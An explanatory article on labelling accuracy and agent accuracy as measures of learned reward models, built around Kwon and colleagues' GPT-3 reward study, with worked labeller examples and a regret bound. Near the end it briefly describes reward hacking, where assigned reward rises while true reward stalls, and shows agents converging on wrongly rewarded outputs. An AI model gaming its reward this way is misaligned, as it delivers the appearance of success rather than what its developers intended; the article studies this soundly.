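# Labelling accuracy and agent accuracy as measures of a learned reward model

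## What do labelling accuracy and agent accuracy measure?

Labelling accuracy and agent accuracy are two measures of a learned reward model, which is a trained or prompted model that assigns rewards to a system in training. Researchers use one when nobody can write the reward as a rule, or when judging every case by hand would cost too much. Labelling accuracy is the share of cases in which the model assigns the right reward. Agent accuracy is the share of cases in which the system, once trained on those rewards, does the right thing. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures for three tasks. The two often rise and fall together, but either can be high while the other is low.

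### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding what it does. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setting, in which the agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action at each time step until the episode ends. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number assigned to a step or a whole episode, and training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each possible output for a prompt, and an episode can be as short as one prompt and one answer.

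The true reward is the reward that defines the intended behaviour. In an Atari game it can be the score. In many other tasks it exists only as an intention. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a "versatile" negotiator, a quality with no obvious formula. Even where a formula looks easy, somebody has to choose it. For example, a maths answer can be right although the steps towards it are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic answer checking, that rewarding such an answer is correct if the designer wanted right answers but a mistake if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

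The reward model replaces the true reward during training. In the method of Kwon and colleagues, the user writes a prompt once, before training, with a few examples of the desired behaviour or a short description of it. The agent then plays an episode. A program turns the episode into text, and a language model (a version of GPT-3) receives that text with a description of the task, the user's prompt, and a question asking whether the behaviour meets the user's objective. A second program converts the reply into 1 or 0. The agent takes that number as its reward, updates its weights and plays the next episode. Kwon and colleagues wrote down a true reward for most of their experiments, but they used it only to check the results.

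In this loop, the reward model labels each new episode, so its labels cover whatever the agent is doing at that stage of its training.

A reward model's labels can also reach the agent through a stored dataset. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from recorded episodes without new interaction, which suits fields such as robotics and healthcare, where trial and error is expensive or unethical. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used recordings of a simulated robot arm, with around 8,000 episodes per task. They fitted a reward model to a small amount of annotation, used it to label every time step of the recordings, and then trained the agent on the labelled recordings, keeping the labels fixed as the agent learned.

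Comparisons between outputs are the remaining route. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues an annotator looks at two clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps long (under two seconds), and picks the better one. The reward model has to reproduce these choices. If S₁ and S₂ are the rewards that it predicts for the two clips, summed over the steps of each clip, then the model's probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is

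exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

and training adjusts the predictions until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that the reward model scores new episodes much as the language model does in the loop above. A wrong label is now a wrong choice between two clips, and it reaches the agent only by way of the fitted model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the same procedure for language models, with pairs of written outputs in place of clips.

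### Labelling accuracy

Write r(x) for the true reward of a case x, and r̂(x) for the reward that the model assigns to it. Let D be a distribution over cases, that is, a rule for which cases come up and how often. Then

labelling accuracy = E[ 1{r̂(x) = r(x)} ], with x drawn from D.

The bracketed term equals 1 when the two rewards agree and 0 when they differ, so its expected value is the probability that they agree on a case from D.

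Labelling accuracy means very little unless D, the set of cases scored, is specified. Kwon and colleagues define it as the mean accuracy of the assigned rewards during training, but they use different kinds of cases in their three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it, they scored the language model on 50 randomly generated proposals. In a negotiation task, they scored it on negotiations that the agent produced as it trained. In a set of small two-player games with four possible outcomes each, they also used a different scoring rule, under which a response that named any incorrect outcome scored 0, even if it also named correct ones.

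The same system can also look accurate or inaccurate depending on what counts as a case. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, an agent is trained without an answer key. It answers each question several times, the most common answer serves as the key, and every answer that matches the key earns a reward. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer seldom matched a wrong key and so correctly earned no reward.

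The length of a case can have a similar effect. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true reward over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000. In a game about covering tiles, their reward model trained on human choices agreed well with the game score over the long stretches but missed fine distinctions over the short ones, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

The most troublesome choice of D is probably between a fixed test set and on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the agent. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs, although the outputs a checker receives in use change as the agent learns. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's prompts and outputs differ substantially from those in training.

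### Agent accuracy

Suppose that the true reward is 1 for a correct episode or output and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

agent accuracy = E[ r(y) ], with y drawn from the final policy.

For agent accuracy, the agent's own behaviour determines the distribution, except for the prompts or starting positions, which the researchers choose and should state. When the true reward can take values other than 0 and 1, studies report either its average or the regret, which is the true reward lost by using the trained agent instead of the best possible one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper limit on this regret under certain conditions.

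The assigned reward r̂ does not appear in this formula. It affects agent accuracy only through training, and every other aspect of training affects agent accuracy too.

Exploration is one such influence, since an agent cannot learn from a reward it never encounters. Ibarz and colleagues included the game Montezuma's Revenge because it is hard to explore, and the agent made no progress there until it was given human demonstrations to start from. The learning algorithm is another influence. Ibarz and colleagues list two possible causes of a bad agent when the labels come from a program that knows the game score: the reward model failed to fit the data, or the agent failed to maximise the reward that the model assigned. Human labels add two more: mislabelling, and a difference between what the annotator wants and what the game counts. A low agent score alone does not show which cause is responsible,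 which is why *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to judging rewards by the behaviour of trained agents. The training budget also matters, because a labelling error that only slows learning lowers the agent's final score more the earlier training stops.

Agents that Kwon and colleagues trained directly on the true reward averaged 84% in the negotiation task, so even perfect labels do not guarantee a perfect score.

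### Precision, recall, squared error and ranking

Plain accuracy gives every error the same weight. For rewards of 1 and 0 there are two kinds of error, and several related measures keep them apart. A false positive is a wrong case that earns a reward, and a false negative is a right case that earns none. The false positive rate is the share of wrong cases that the model rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of right cases that it leaves unrewarded. If p is the share of right cases in D, then

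labelling accuracy = 1 − p × (false negative rate) − (1 − p) × (false positive rate).

When right cases are rare, p is small, so false negatives barely lower labelling accuracy. A model that never rewards anything still has a labelling accuracy of 1 − p.

Precision is the share of rewarded cases that are right. Recall is the share of right cases that are rewarded, which equals one minus the false negative rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong, usually report some of these measures. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid verifier for mathematics in which a rule-based program marks each answer and a language model then rechecks only the answers the program rejected. The hybrid's precision stayed above 98%, and its recall was about 3 points higher than with the rules alone.

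A verifier's precision depends partly on what share of the agent's outputs are right. Take a verifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If 10% of the agent's outputs are right, half of the rewards go to wrong outputs, so precision is 50%. If the agent improves until 80% of its outputs are right, precision rises to 97% without any change in the verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, faced this problem when they trained two agents on programming problems, each with a different language model as judge. They measured each judge on its own agent's outputs, and they caution that the two sets of figures do not compare the judges on equal terms.

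Exact agreement is too strict a test for graded rewards, and the natural replacement is mean squared error, the expected value of (r̂(x) − r(x))². With rewards of 1 and 0, this equals one minus labelling accuracy. With graded rewards, it penalises differences that don't affect the agent's choices. For example, if every episode is a single choice, adding 5 to all rewards produces a squared error of 25 but doesn't change the best choice. Gleave and colleagues set out which changes are harmless in general. These include multiplying all rewards by a positive number and potential shaping, a family of adjustments whose effect on an episode's total depends only on the starting state. The reward models of Ibarz and colleagues had no natural scale, because a comparison shows which clip is better but doesn't fix any units. The researchers therefore plotted predicted against true reward and looked for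 a straight line.

Ranking accuracy avoids the problem of scale by asking only about order. It is the share of comparisons in which the reward model puts the truly better output first, and for language models it is the usual form of labelling accuracy. Razin and colleagues define it, for a distribution D over pairs of outputs y and y′, as

ranking accuracy = E[ 1{ sign(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = sign(r(y) − r(y′)) } ].

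The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so if two outputs have equal true reward, the model must score them equally to be counted as correct. Many test sets contain only pairs in which one output is better than the other, so ties in the true reward do not occur. Rank correlation is a closely related measure that summarises how well two orderings of a whole list agree.

### Three labellers

Suppose one prompt has 100 possible outputs, 10 of which are correct, and D gives every output the same weight. An agent that initially chooses each output with equal probability starts with an agent accuracy of 10%. We can use this example to compare three ways of labelling the outputs.

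Labeller A rewards the ten correct outputs and, by mistake, one incorrect output. This is one error in 100 cases, so its labelling accuracy is 99%. The agent's accuracy depends on which of the rewarded outputs it chooses. If it spreads its choices evenly over all eleven, it is right 10 times in 11, or about 91%. If it always chooses the incorrect one, its accuracy is 0%, and the rewards do not discourage this because all eleven outputs earn the same amount. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when training uses right-or-wrong rewards, the objective does not depend on how an agent divides its probability among the outputs that count as correct.

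Agents do settle on few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites reports of this from several domains, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces it with eight small, randomly generated starting models. In that experiment, the share of valid outputs rose to 99.6% while entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its choices, fell towards zero. If an agent were equally likely to settle on any one of the eleven rewarded outputs, its accuracy would end at 100% in ten training runs out of eleven and at 0% in the other. The average would again be 10/11, but a study with a single run would get a result of either 100% or 0%.

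Labeller B rewards only one of the ten correct outputs. It makes nine errors, so its labelling accuracy is 91%. An agent that finds the rewarded output and settles on it has an agent accuracy of 100%, since it needs only one correct output. However, that output is harder to find. If the agent samples eight outputs at a time, uniformly at random with replacement, a batch contains a rewarded output about 8% of the time, compared with 61% under labeller A.

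Labeller C rewards no outputs, so it is right about the 90 incorrect outputs and wrong about the ten correct ones, giving it a labelling accuracy of 90%. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training method for language models, compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that a group with identical rewards gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the policy. The agent therefore learns nothing from Labeller C, and its accuracy stays at 10%. This is the extreme case of low reward variance, where the model's scores for the agent's likely outputs are too close together for the agent to learn much from them.

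| | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs rewarded | 10 correct, 1 incorrect | 1 correct | none |
| Labelling accuracy, all outputs weighted equally | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| Labelling accuracy, half the weight on correct outputs | 99.4% | 55% | 50% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 100% | undefined |
| Recall | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking accuracy, pairs of one correct and one incorrect output | 98.9% | 10% | 0% |
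| Agent accuracy | 90.9% if the agent settles evenly, 0% if it settles on the incorrect output | 100% if the agent finds the rewarded output | 10% |

Labellers B and C differ by one percentage point in labelling accuracy, but their agents differ by up to 90 points in agent accuracy. Labeller A scores higher than B on every measure of the labels except precision, yet its agent's accuracy can still end up at zero. Precision is the closest of these measures to agent accuracy here, because an agent that spreads evenly over the rewarded outputs has an accuracy equal to the precision. Recall has more to do with how hard the rewards are to find. *FOUNDER* (2025), which presents a method for training agents in simulated worlds, reports precision, recall and F1 for its learned rewards and favours precision. It argues that mistaking bad behaviour for good during training matters far more than overlooking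 some of the good.

That advice fits the example only if training goes well for labeller B. Many training set-ups add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum of such training, where each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). If all outputs start equally likely, those with equal rewards therefore stay equally likely, which is the case in which A's agent settles evenly. With β = 0.1, agent accuracy is 91% under labeller A and 99.6% under B. With β = 0.2, it is 86% under A and 64% under B, because the heavier penalty leaves more probability on the 99 outputs that B does not reward. Doubling β therefore changes B from the better labeller to the worse one by agent accuracy, while labelling accuracy stays at 99%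 for A and 91% for B because it does not depend on the agent.

How ties are counted can change the figures almost as much. Razin and colleagues count a pair of truly equal outputs as correctly ranked only if both get the same score. Under that definition, and with all possible pairs in the test, B's ranking accuracy is 83% instead of 10%, and C's is 82% instead of zero, because most pairs consist of two incorrect outputs, which both labellers correctly score as equal.

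Finally, let D be the trained agent's outputs. If A's agent has settled on the incorrect output, A's labelling accuracy is now 0%, although the same labeller scored 99% before training. When an agent produces only rewarded outputs, the labels are correct exactly when the outputs are, so labelling accuracy equals agent accuracy. C's agent never earns a reward, so the labels are correct only on the 90% of its outputs that are wrong.

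### What each metric is good for

Labelling accuracy is cheap. Once a set of cases with known true rewards exists, scoring another reward model takes a pass over the set and no training at all. The alternative adds up quickly. Each training run of Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, for an agent of modest size, so they repeated only their most important configurations with several random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, developed a method for settings in which running an agent is expensive or unsafe, and they judged its reward functions directly, by rank correlation with the true reward over 500 recorded episodes. (They took the episodes from various stages in the training of an agent on the true reward. That is their D.)

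Labelling accuracy also helps separate faults in the reward model from faults in the agent's training. If a reward model agrees with the true reward on the cases that matter and the agent still performs poorly, the fault lies somewhere in the agent's training, and more annotation is unlikely to help. Ibarz and colleagues applied this reasoning to reward models they had trained on simulated preferences. In most games the learned reward tracked the game score reasonably well, so a poor fit could not explain the weak results.

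Agent accuracy measures the outcome people want. It counts each labelling error according to how much it affected the agent, so errors with no effect don't count. But it covers only the test conditions. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three reachable states. The user ranks them first, second and third, and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The agent goes to the best state and gets a perfect score. If that state later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to the worst one. Checking the reward model's rankings would have revealed the error before the change.

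Both metrics need a true reward to compare with, but *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that reward learning is useful precisely when nobody can specify the reward by hand. Experiments therefore use tasks where the true reward is available. Plesner and colleagues ran unit tests on the programs their agents wrote and used the results to evaluate the judges during training. They scored the agents separately with the same kind of test. They call these tests error-free but add that a finite set of tests cannot prove a program correct on every input. In one small pilot study, Kwon and colleagues used human ratings in place of a true reward. Ten people picked a negotiating style and then rated how well the trained agents matched it on a scale from 1 to 5.

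## What did the study that reported both metrics find?

Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-3's rewards beat a baseline's on both labelling accuracy and agent accuracy in all three of their tasks. The gap between the two metrics varied widely. They were almost equal in the Ultimatum Game. Agent accuracy was far higher than labelling accuracy in the matrix games, which are two-player games with four outcomes, and lower in the negotiation task.

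The study used the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, where a language model gives its most probable reply. In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation task, the prompt contained examples of the desired behaviour, and the baseline was a small neural network trained on the same examples by supervised learning. The matrix games came with no examples to train on, so the baseline was GPT-3 itself, with a prompt that asked which options the players should select but left out the objective. The researchers also trained agents directly on the true reward, and ran everything with three random seeds.

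| Task | Source of rewards | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | GPT-3 | 91% | 90% |
| | Supervised model | 67% | 67% |
| | True reward | (100%) | 100% |
| Matrix games | GPT-3 | 61% | 88% |
| | GPT-3 without the objective | 19% | 54% |
| | True reward | (100%) | 100% |
| Negotiation | GPT-3 | 90% | 80% |
| | Supervised model | 50% | 33% |
| | True reward | (100%) | 84% |

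Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-3 led the baseline by about 35 percentage points on both metrics, but the two leads were not equal in every task. In the matrix games, GPT-3 led by 42 points on labelling accuracy and 34 on agent accuracy. In negotiation, it led by 40 points on labelling accuracy and 47 on agent accuracy.

The spreads around these averages are large. For GPT-3, they are 27 points on labels and 26 on agents in the Ultimatum Game, 41 on labels in the matrix games, and 22 on labels and 33 on agents in negotiation. For the supervised model in negotiation, they are 47 on labels and 42 on agents. Some of this spread is unavoidable, because ones and zeros that average 90% have a standard deviation of 30 points however many there are. So the averages may be less uncertain than the spreads suggest, but with three seeds a difference of a few points is still weak evidence.

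### The Ultimatum Game

The agent plays the Responder, who accepts or rejects the proposed split, and a rejection leaves both players with nothing. People often reject splits they find unfair, even though a purely self-interested Responder would accept any offer, and Kwon and colleagues based their true rewards on this behaviour. One imagined user rejects any offer below 30% of the money, and others set the limit at 60%, $10 or $100. A fifth user rejects everything except an even split, and both GPT-3 and the supervised model labelled this objective perfectly.

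The supervised model labelled about as well as GPT-3 when it had ten examples. GPT-3 remained accurate with one example and a short explanation of it, but the supervised model, which could not take text as input, got worse. The 24-point difference in the table must therefore come mostly from the single-example condition.

Agent accuracy rose and fell with labelling accuracy, by similar amounts. When the researchers removed the explanation from the single-example prompt, labelling accuracy fell by 32 points and agent accuracy by 29. When they kept the explanation but removed the description of the game, labelling accuracy rose by 8 points and agent accuracy by 9. With ten unexplained examples, removing the description lowered labelling accuracy by 4.4 points and agent accuracy by 5.3.

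This is because each proposal in the game has exactly one right response and one wrong one. If the reward model mislabels one response, both earn equal rewards, and an agent that breaks ties at random is right half the time. If it mislabels both, the agent learns the wrong response. Either way, the agent's expected error on that proposal equals the share of the two labels that are wrong. Agent accuracy should therefore match labelling accuracy, provided that training works, both metrics cover the same proposals, and labelling accuracy counts the two responses equally.

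### The matrix games

Kwon and colleagues used four standard games: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each, the four outcomes are the combinations of the two players' actions, and the agent simply chooses one. The user's objective is one of the following:

- total welfare, which selects the outcomes with the greatest sum of payoffs
- equality, which selects those that pay both players the same
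- Rawlsian fairness, which selects those where the worse-off player gets the most
- Pareto-optimality, which selects those where no change could help one player without hurting the other

GPT-3 received the list of outcomes and payoffs and named the ones that met the objective.

Agents trained on these labels had perfect accuracy for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two objectives, although average labelling accuracy was only 61%. Kwon and colleagues say this is because an agent needs only one right outcome, while the labels have to cover all of them. The same was true of Labeller B in the earlier example, but that example had 100 outputs. Here there are only four outcomes, so the agent can easily find the rewarded one.

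For example, the four outcomes in the study's version of Chicken pay the two players (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and all but the last are Pareto-optimal. If GPT-3 names only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal, it misses two right outcomes, but the agent still learns to choose (2, 2) and scores 100%. Only (2, 2) satisfies Rawlsian fairness. If GPT-3 names both (2, 2) and (1, 3) as satisfying it, the researchers' rule gives the response a labelling score of 0 because it includes a wrong outcome. Three of the four outcomes still have the right label, and an agent that picks between the two rewarded outcomes at random has an even chance of being right.

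The two metrics also have different chance levels. An agent that picks at random in this game of Chicken picks a Pareto-optimal outcome 75% of the time. Kwon and colleagues report that random labels have an average accuracy over the four games of 12.5% each for total welfare and equality, 7.8% for Rawlsian fairness and 17.2% for Pareto-optimality.

These chance levels suggest how incomplete answers were scored. With the usual payoffs for the other three games, all four published figures can be reproduced exactly if a random labeller names each outcome with probability one half and a response with no wrong outcomes scores the share of the right ones it names. With the same payoffs, a random agent would be right 44%, 50%, 31% and 56% of the time on the four objectives, or 45% on average. The 54% for agents trained without the objective is therefore only modestly above chance, although 54% on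 the labels would have been far above it.

The 61% and the 88% probably don't cover the same cases either. The researchers presented each game in its regular form and again with the payoffs shuffled among the outcomes, because the standard games were probably in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 48 points above the baseline in regular order and 36 points above it in scrambled order. The mean of these is 42, which is the difference between the 61% and 19% in the table, so the labelling average seems to include both orders. The agent results are for the regular order, and their average across the four objectives is 87.5%, which matches the table's 88%.

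If the baseline labelled both orders equally well, GPT-3's labelling accuracy in regular order was about 67%, which is 62% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The agents got 78% of the way, so the gap between the metrics is then 16 points instead of 27. The remaining gap is roughly the benefit of needing only one right outcome.

Some of the labelling errors had an identifiable source. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to define each objective, it defined three of the four correctly but got Rawlsian fairness only partly right. It also applied correctly stated definitions inconsistently.

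### The negotiation task

The agent, Alice, bargains with a fixed model, Bob, over a set of books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items, an episode can last up to 100 steps, and neither scores anything if they fail to agree. Before reinforcement learning, Alice learned from a dataset of human negotiations. The prompt for GPT-3 contained three negotiations, each with a yes or no label and a short explanation.

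Kwon and colleagues trained Alice to negotiate in four styles. A Versatile negotiator never makes the same proposal twice, a Stubborn one keeps repeating a proposal, a Competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a Push-Over ends with fewer. Neither GPT-3 nor the supervised model received these definitions.

The agents learned recognisably different styles from GPT-3's rewards. On average, the Competitive agent finished 2.9 points ahead of Bob and the Push-Over agent finished 3 points behind him, in a game with a maximum score of 10. Within a negotiation, 99% of the Versatile agent's utterances were unique, compared with 52% of the Stubborn agent's.

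GPT-3's labels were about as accurate in negotiation as in the Ultimatum Game (90% and 91%), but its agents were 10 points less accurate, so worse labels can't explain the drop. Agents trained on the true reward reached 100% in the Ultimatum Game and only 84% in negotiation, so 16 of the 20 points that separate GPT-3's negotiation agents from a perfect score also appear with perfect labels. In one example from Kwon and colleagues, Competitive agents trained on the true reward ended more negotiations in disagreement, which leaves both sides with nothing and counts as a failure. The remaining 4 points are not a clean estimate of how much labelling errors lowered agent accuracy, because an agent trained on GPT-3's nearly perfect labels can do better than one trained on the true reward.

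#### The Versatile style

The supervised model matched GPT-3's labelling accuracy for only one style, Versatile, and its agent did much worse than GPT-3's on that style. The supervised model answered no to 96% of the negotiations it labelled, and 70% of those negotiations were not versatile. Its labelling accuracy must have been between 66% and 74%, depending on how many of its few yes answers were right. A model that always answered no would have scored 70%.

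This labelling score is respectable, but the rewards gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. Even if every yes was correct, the model rewarded only 4 of every 30 versatile negotiations, a recall of 13%. The agent was seldom rewarded for being versatile, so it rarely became versatile, which kept the model's no answers correct. If the agent had learned to be versatile in 90% of its negotiations, a model that always answered no would have been correct on only 10% of them.

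#### GPT-2

The two metrics differed most in a test with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Averaged over the negotiation styles, GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 15 points lower than GPT-3's, and its agent accuracy was 49 points lower. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 24 points higher than the supervised model's, but its agent accuracy was 2.7 points lower. These differences and the averages in the table imply that GPT-2 had a labelling accuracy of roughly 75% and an agent accuracy of roughly 30%.

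Kwon and colleagues do not explain the result. The Versatile case suggests one possible cause. If an agent is right in only about 30% of its negotiations, a model that always outputs "no" labels about 70% of them correctly, so a labelling accuracy of 75% may reflect little ability to identify the negotiations in which the agent is right. Averaging over styles could also contribute. A model that labels one style almost perfectly and the others badly can train one good agent, while a model that labels every style with 75% accuracy might train none. Separate false positive and false negative rates for each style would help to decide between these explanations.

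The GPT-2 result also weakens the paper's conclusions that the supervised model needs hundreds more examples to match GPT-3 and that GPT-3 is robust to changes in the prompt, because both rely on labelling accuracy alone. For the Stubborn style, GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 91% with synonyms such as "Headstrong", 93% with other example negotiations and 79% with other explanations. The supervised model reached 58%, so GPT-3 stayed ahead on labels throughout. But changing the explanations lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by 18 points, and the smaller 15-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-2 came with a very large drop in agent accuracy.

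### How the design affects the comparison

Kwon and colleagues define labelling accuracy as a measurement taken during training, but in two of the three tasks they collected the labels in batches and saved them. In the Ultimatum Game, they used GPT-3's saved answers for the 50 proposals both to measure labelling accuracy and to reward the agent. In the matrix games, they queried GPT-3 in a batch and trained the agents on the saved labels. They did this because their budget for GPT-3 queries was limited.

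This does little harm to the measurement of the labels, because an agent with two possible responses or four possible outcomes can't produce behaviour that the labels fail to cover. But for the same reason, these two tasks can't reveal a reward model that works on early behaviour and fails on what the agent does later. Of the three tasks, only negotiation could reveal one, since each new episode can contain a sequence of proposals that nobody has labelled before.

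Negotiation has a different problem. Each reward model labels the episodes of the agent it is training, so GPT-3's 90% and the supervised model's 50% come from different sets of negotiations. Accuracy can depend on which agent produced the episodes. *RLAnything* (2026), which describes a system that trains an agent, its reward model and its tasks together, reports that when only the agent was trained, step-by-step rewards were 47.0% accurate on episodes from one language model and 56.5% accurate on episodes from another.

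A better agent can also make episodes easier to label. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), a language model compares pairs of episodes sampled during training, and a program with access to the true reward checks its choices. In the full method, the language model also generates episodes as extra training data for the reward model. Labelling accuracy was higher when this step was included. The paper suggests that the step improved the agent, which then produced more varied episodes that were easier to judge. If so, a correlation between the two metrics can arise partly from better agents raising labelling accuracy, as well as from better labels improving agents. Scoring all reward models on one shared set of episodes, as well as on their own agents' episodes, would separate the two effects.

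Other choices favoured either the supervised baseline or GPT-3. In the Ultimatum Game, the researchers kept the version of the supervised model that did best on the 50 test proposals. This favours the baseline, so GPT-3's real advantage on labels may be larger than reported. In the matrix games, they adjusted the wording of GPT-3's prompt until it gave accurate results on Battle of the Sexes, which favours GPT-3 because that was also one of the four test games. In the rare cases where GPT-3 answered something other than yes or no in the Ultimatum Game or in negotiation, they skipped the episode in training and left it out of labelling accuracy, although a user would presumably count such a reply as a failure.

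### The pilot with human users

Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot study that used human ratings in place of a true reward. The ten participants could each choose one of the four existing styles or invent their own. Four chose accommodating styles such as Polite or Considerate, four chose tougher ones such as Stubborn or Ambitious, and two chose Versatile.

Each person looked at ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and picked three as examples: one that showed the desired style, one that did not, and a third of either kind. They marked each example with a yes or no and briefly explained why. The researchers put these examples into GPT-3's prompt and trained an agent. They then reversed every yes and no and trained a second agent to negotiate in the opposite style.

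The users rated both agents on ten test negotiations. On the five-point scale, the agent with the chosen style averaged 3.72 and the agent with the opposite style averaged 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). So the rewards carried information about what the users wanted, including for styles the researchers had never defined.

This comparison is a weak test, however, because an agent trained towards a style should look more like it than an agent trained away from it, even if many of the labels are wrong. A comparison with the supervised baseline, or with the agent before this training, would have been a stronger test. The pilot also has no labelling accuracy to compare with the ratings, because nobody had labelled the training episodes with the users' own judgements.

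### Related measurements before and after 2023

Researchers had checked both the rewards and the agent before 2023. Ibarz and colleagues did so for Atari games in 2018. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) studied rewards that depend on what happened earlier in an episode. In five tasks with a known true reward, it tested separately how well the models reconstructed that reward and how well they worked for training agents. Kwon and colleagues added a simple presentation, in which both measurements are accuracies against the same true reward and appear one above the other for each objective.

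*The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024) later took up the labelling method, citing Kwon and colleagues for the idea that a language model can judge whether a situation meets a written goal. Asking the language model about every combination of situation and goal would have been impractical, so the researchers trained small networks to reproduce its answers. In BabyAI, a simulated environment with written instructions, the networks' rewards agreed with the true ones almost 100% of the time.

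*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) comes closer to linking the two measurements. It trains a language model to plan tool use and compares two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for complete tool use. A larger language model assigns both. On 925 hand-marked episodes, the tool-use reward was right 74.6% of the time and the answer reward 65.3%. The paper connects the more accurate reward with more stable and effective training. But the episodes came from the planner before reinforcement learning, so the figures do not measure how accurate either reward was on the behaviour it later helped to produce.

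*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) trained the same language model twice, changing only the labels that defined the reward. Its main test compared the trained models' answers with physicians' answers on 50 medical cases. A difference in agent accuracy larger than chance variation between runs must therefore come from the labels, which is harder to establish when the reward models also differ in how they produce their scores.

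According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), ranking accuracy is popular for language models largely because people can say which output they prefer, so no one has to write down a true reward. The paper uses a version in which the reward model has to pick the one output that is better than several others. With three worse outputs, guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% for a pair, so ranking accuracies from different test sets are not directly comparable.

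*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the closest later equivalent of the original pair of metrics. It examines training with majority votes in place of an answer key. Its "reward accuracy" is labelling accuracy over the sampled outputs, and its "ground truth reward" is the average true reward of those same outputs. When answers are either right or wrong, this average is the agent's accuracy at that point in training. Using the same outputs for both metrics removes the mismatch between test cases that complicates the matrix-game averages.

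The paper also tracks the average assigned reward. The paper treats a divergence from the average true reward as a sign of reward hacking, in which the assigned reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. The difference between the two averages equals the share of outputs wrongly rewarded minus the share wrongly left unrewarded, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. If each kind affects 10% of outputs, the averages are identical, but reward accuracy is only 80%.

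## When does accurate labelling guarantee a good agent?

Accurate labelling guarantees a good agent if the labels are accurate on the outputs of both the best possible policy and the trained agent, and if training comes close to maximising the assigned reward. Accuracy on any other set of cases helps only as far as that set covers these outputs. Low accuracy can be harmless, because some changes to a reward make every label wrong without changing the best policy.

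### The basic bound

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its expected assigned reward. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that comes out of training. The regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the assigned rewards of both policies gives

regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The left bracket is the amount by which the reward model undervalues the best policy, and the right bracket is the amount by which it overvalues the trained agent. The middle bracket is at most the optimisation gap g, which is the highest assigned reward any policy could earn minus the assigned reward the trained agent earns. If training maximises the assigned reward perfectly, g is zero.

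Now take a one-step task with rewards of 0 and 1. A false negative makes the true reward exceed the assigned reward by 1, a false positive does the reverse, and a correct label contributes nothing. Neither of the outer brackets can therefore exceed the error rate on the policy concerned. If e(π) is the share of π's outputs with a wrong label, then

regret ≤ e(π*) + e(π̂) + g.

For example, if the labels are wrong on 2% of the best policy's outputs and 5% of the trained agent's, and the gap is 1 point, the agent's accuracy is at most 8 points below the best policy's. If some policy is always right, the agent's accuracy is at least 92%. The bound is often loose because it counts every labelling error, while only false negatives on the best policy's outputs and false positives on the trained agent's can add to the agent's shortfall.

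If labeller A's agent settles on the incorrect output that A rewards, e(π̂) is 100%. Under labeller C, e(π*) is 100%. In both cases, the bound allows any regret. Labeller B does better because we can take π* to be the policy that always gives the one output that B rewards, and then both error rates are zero once the agent has found that output.

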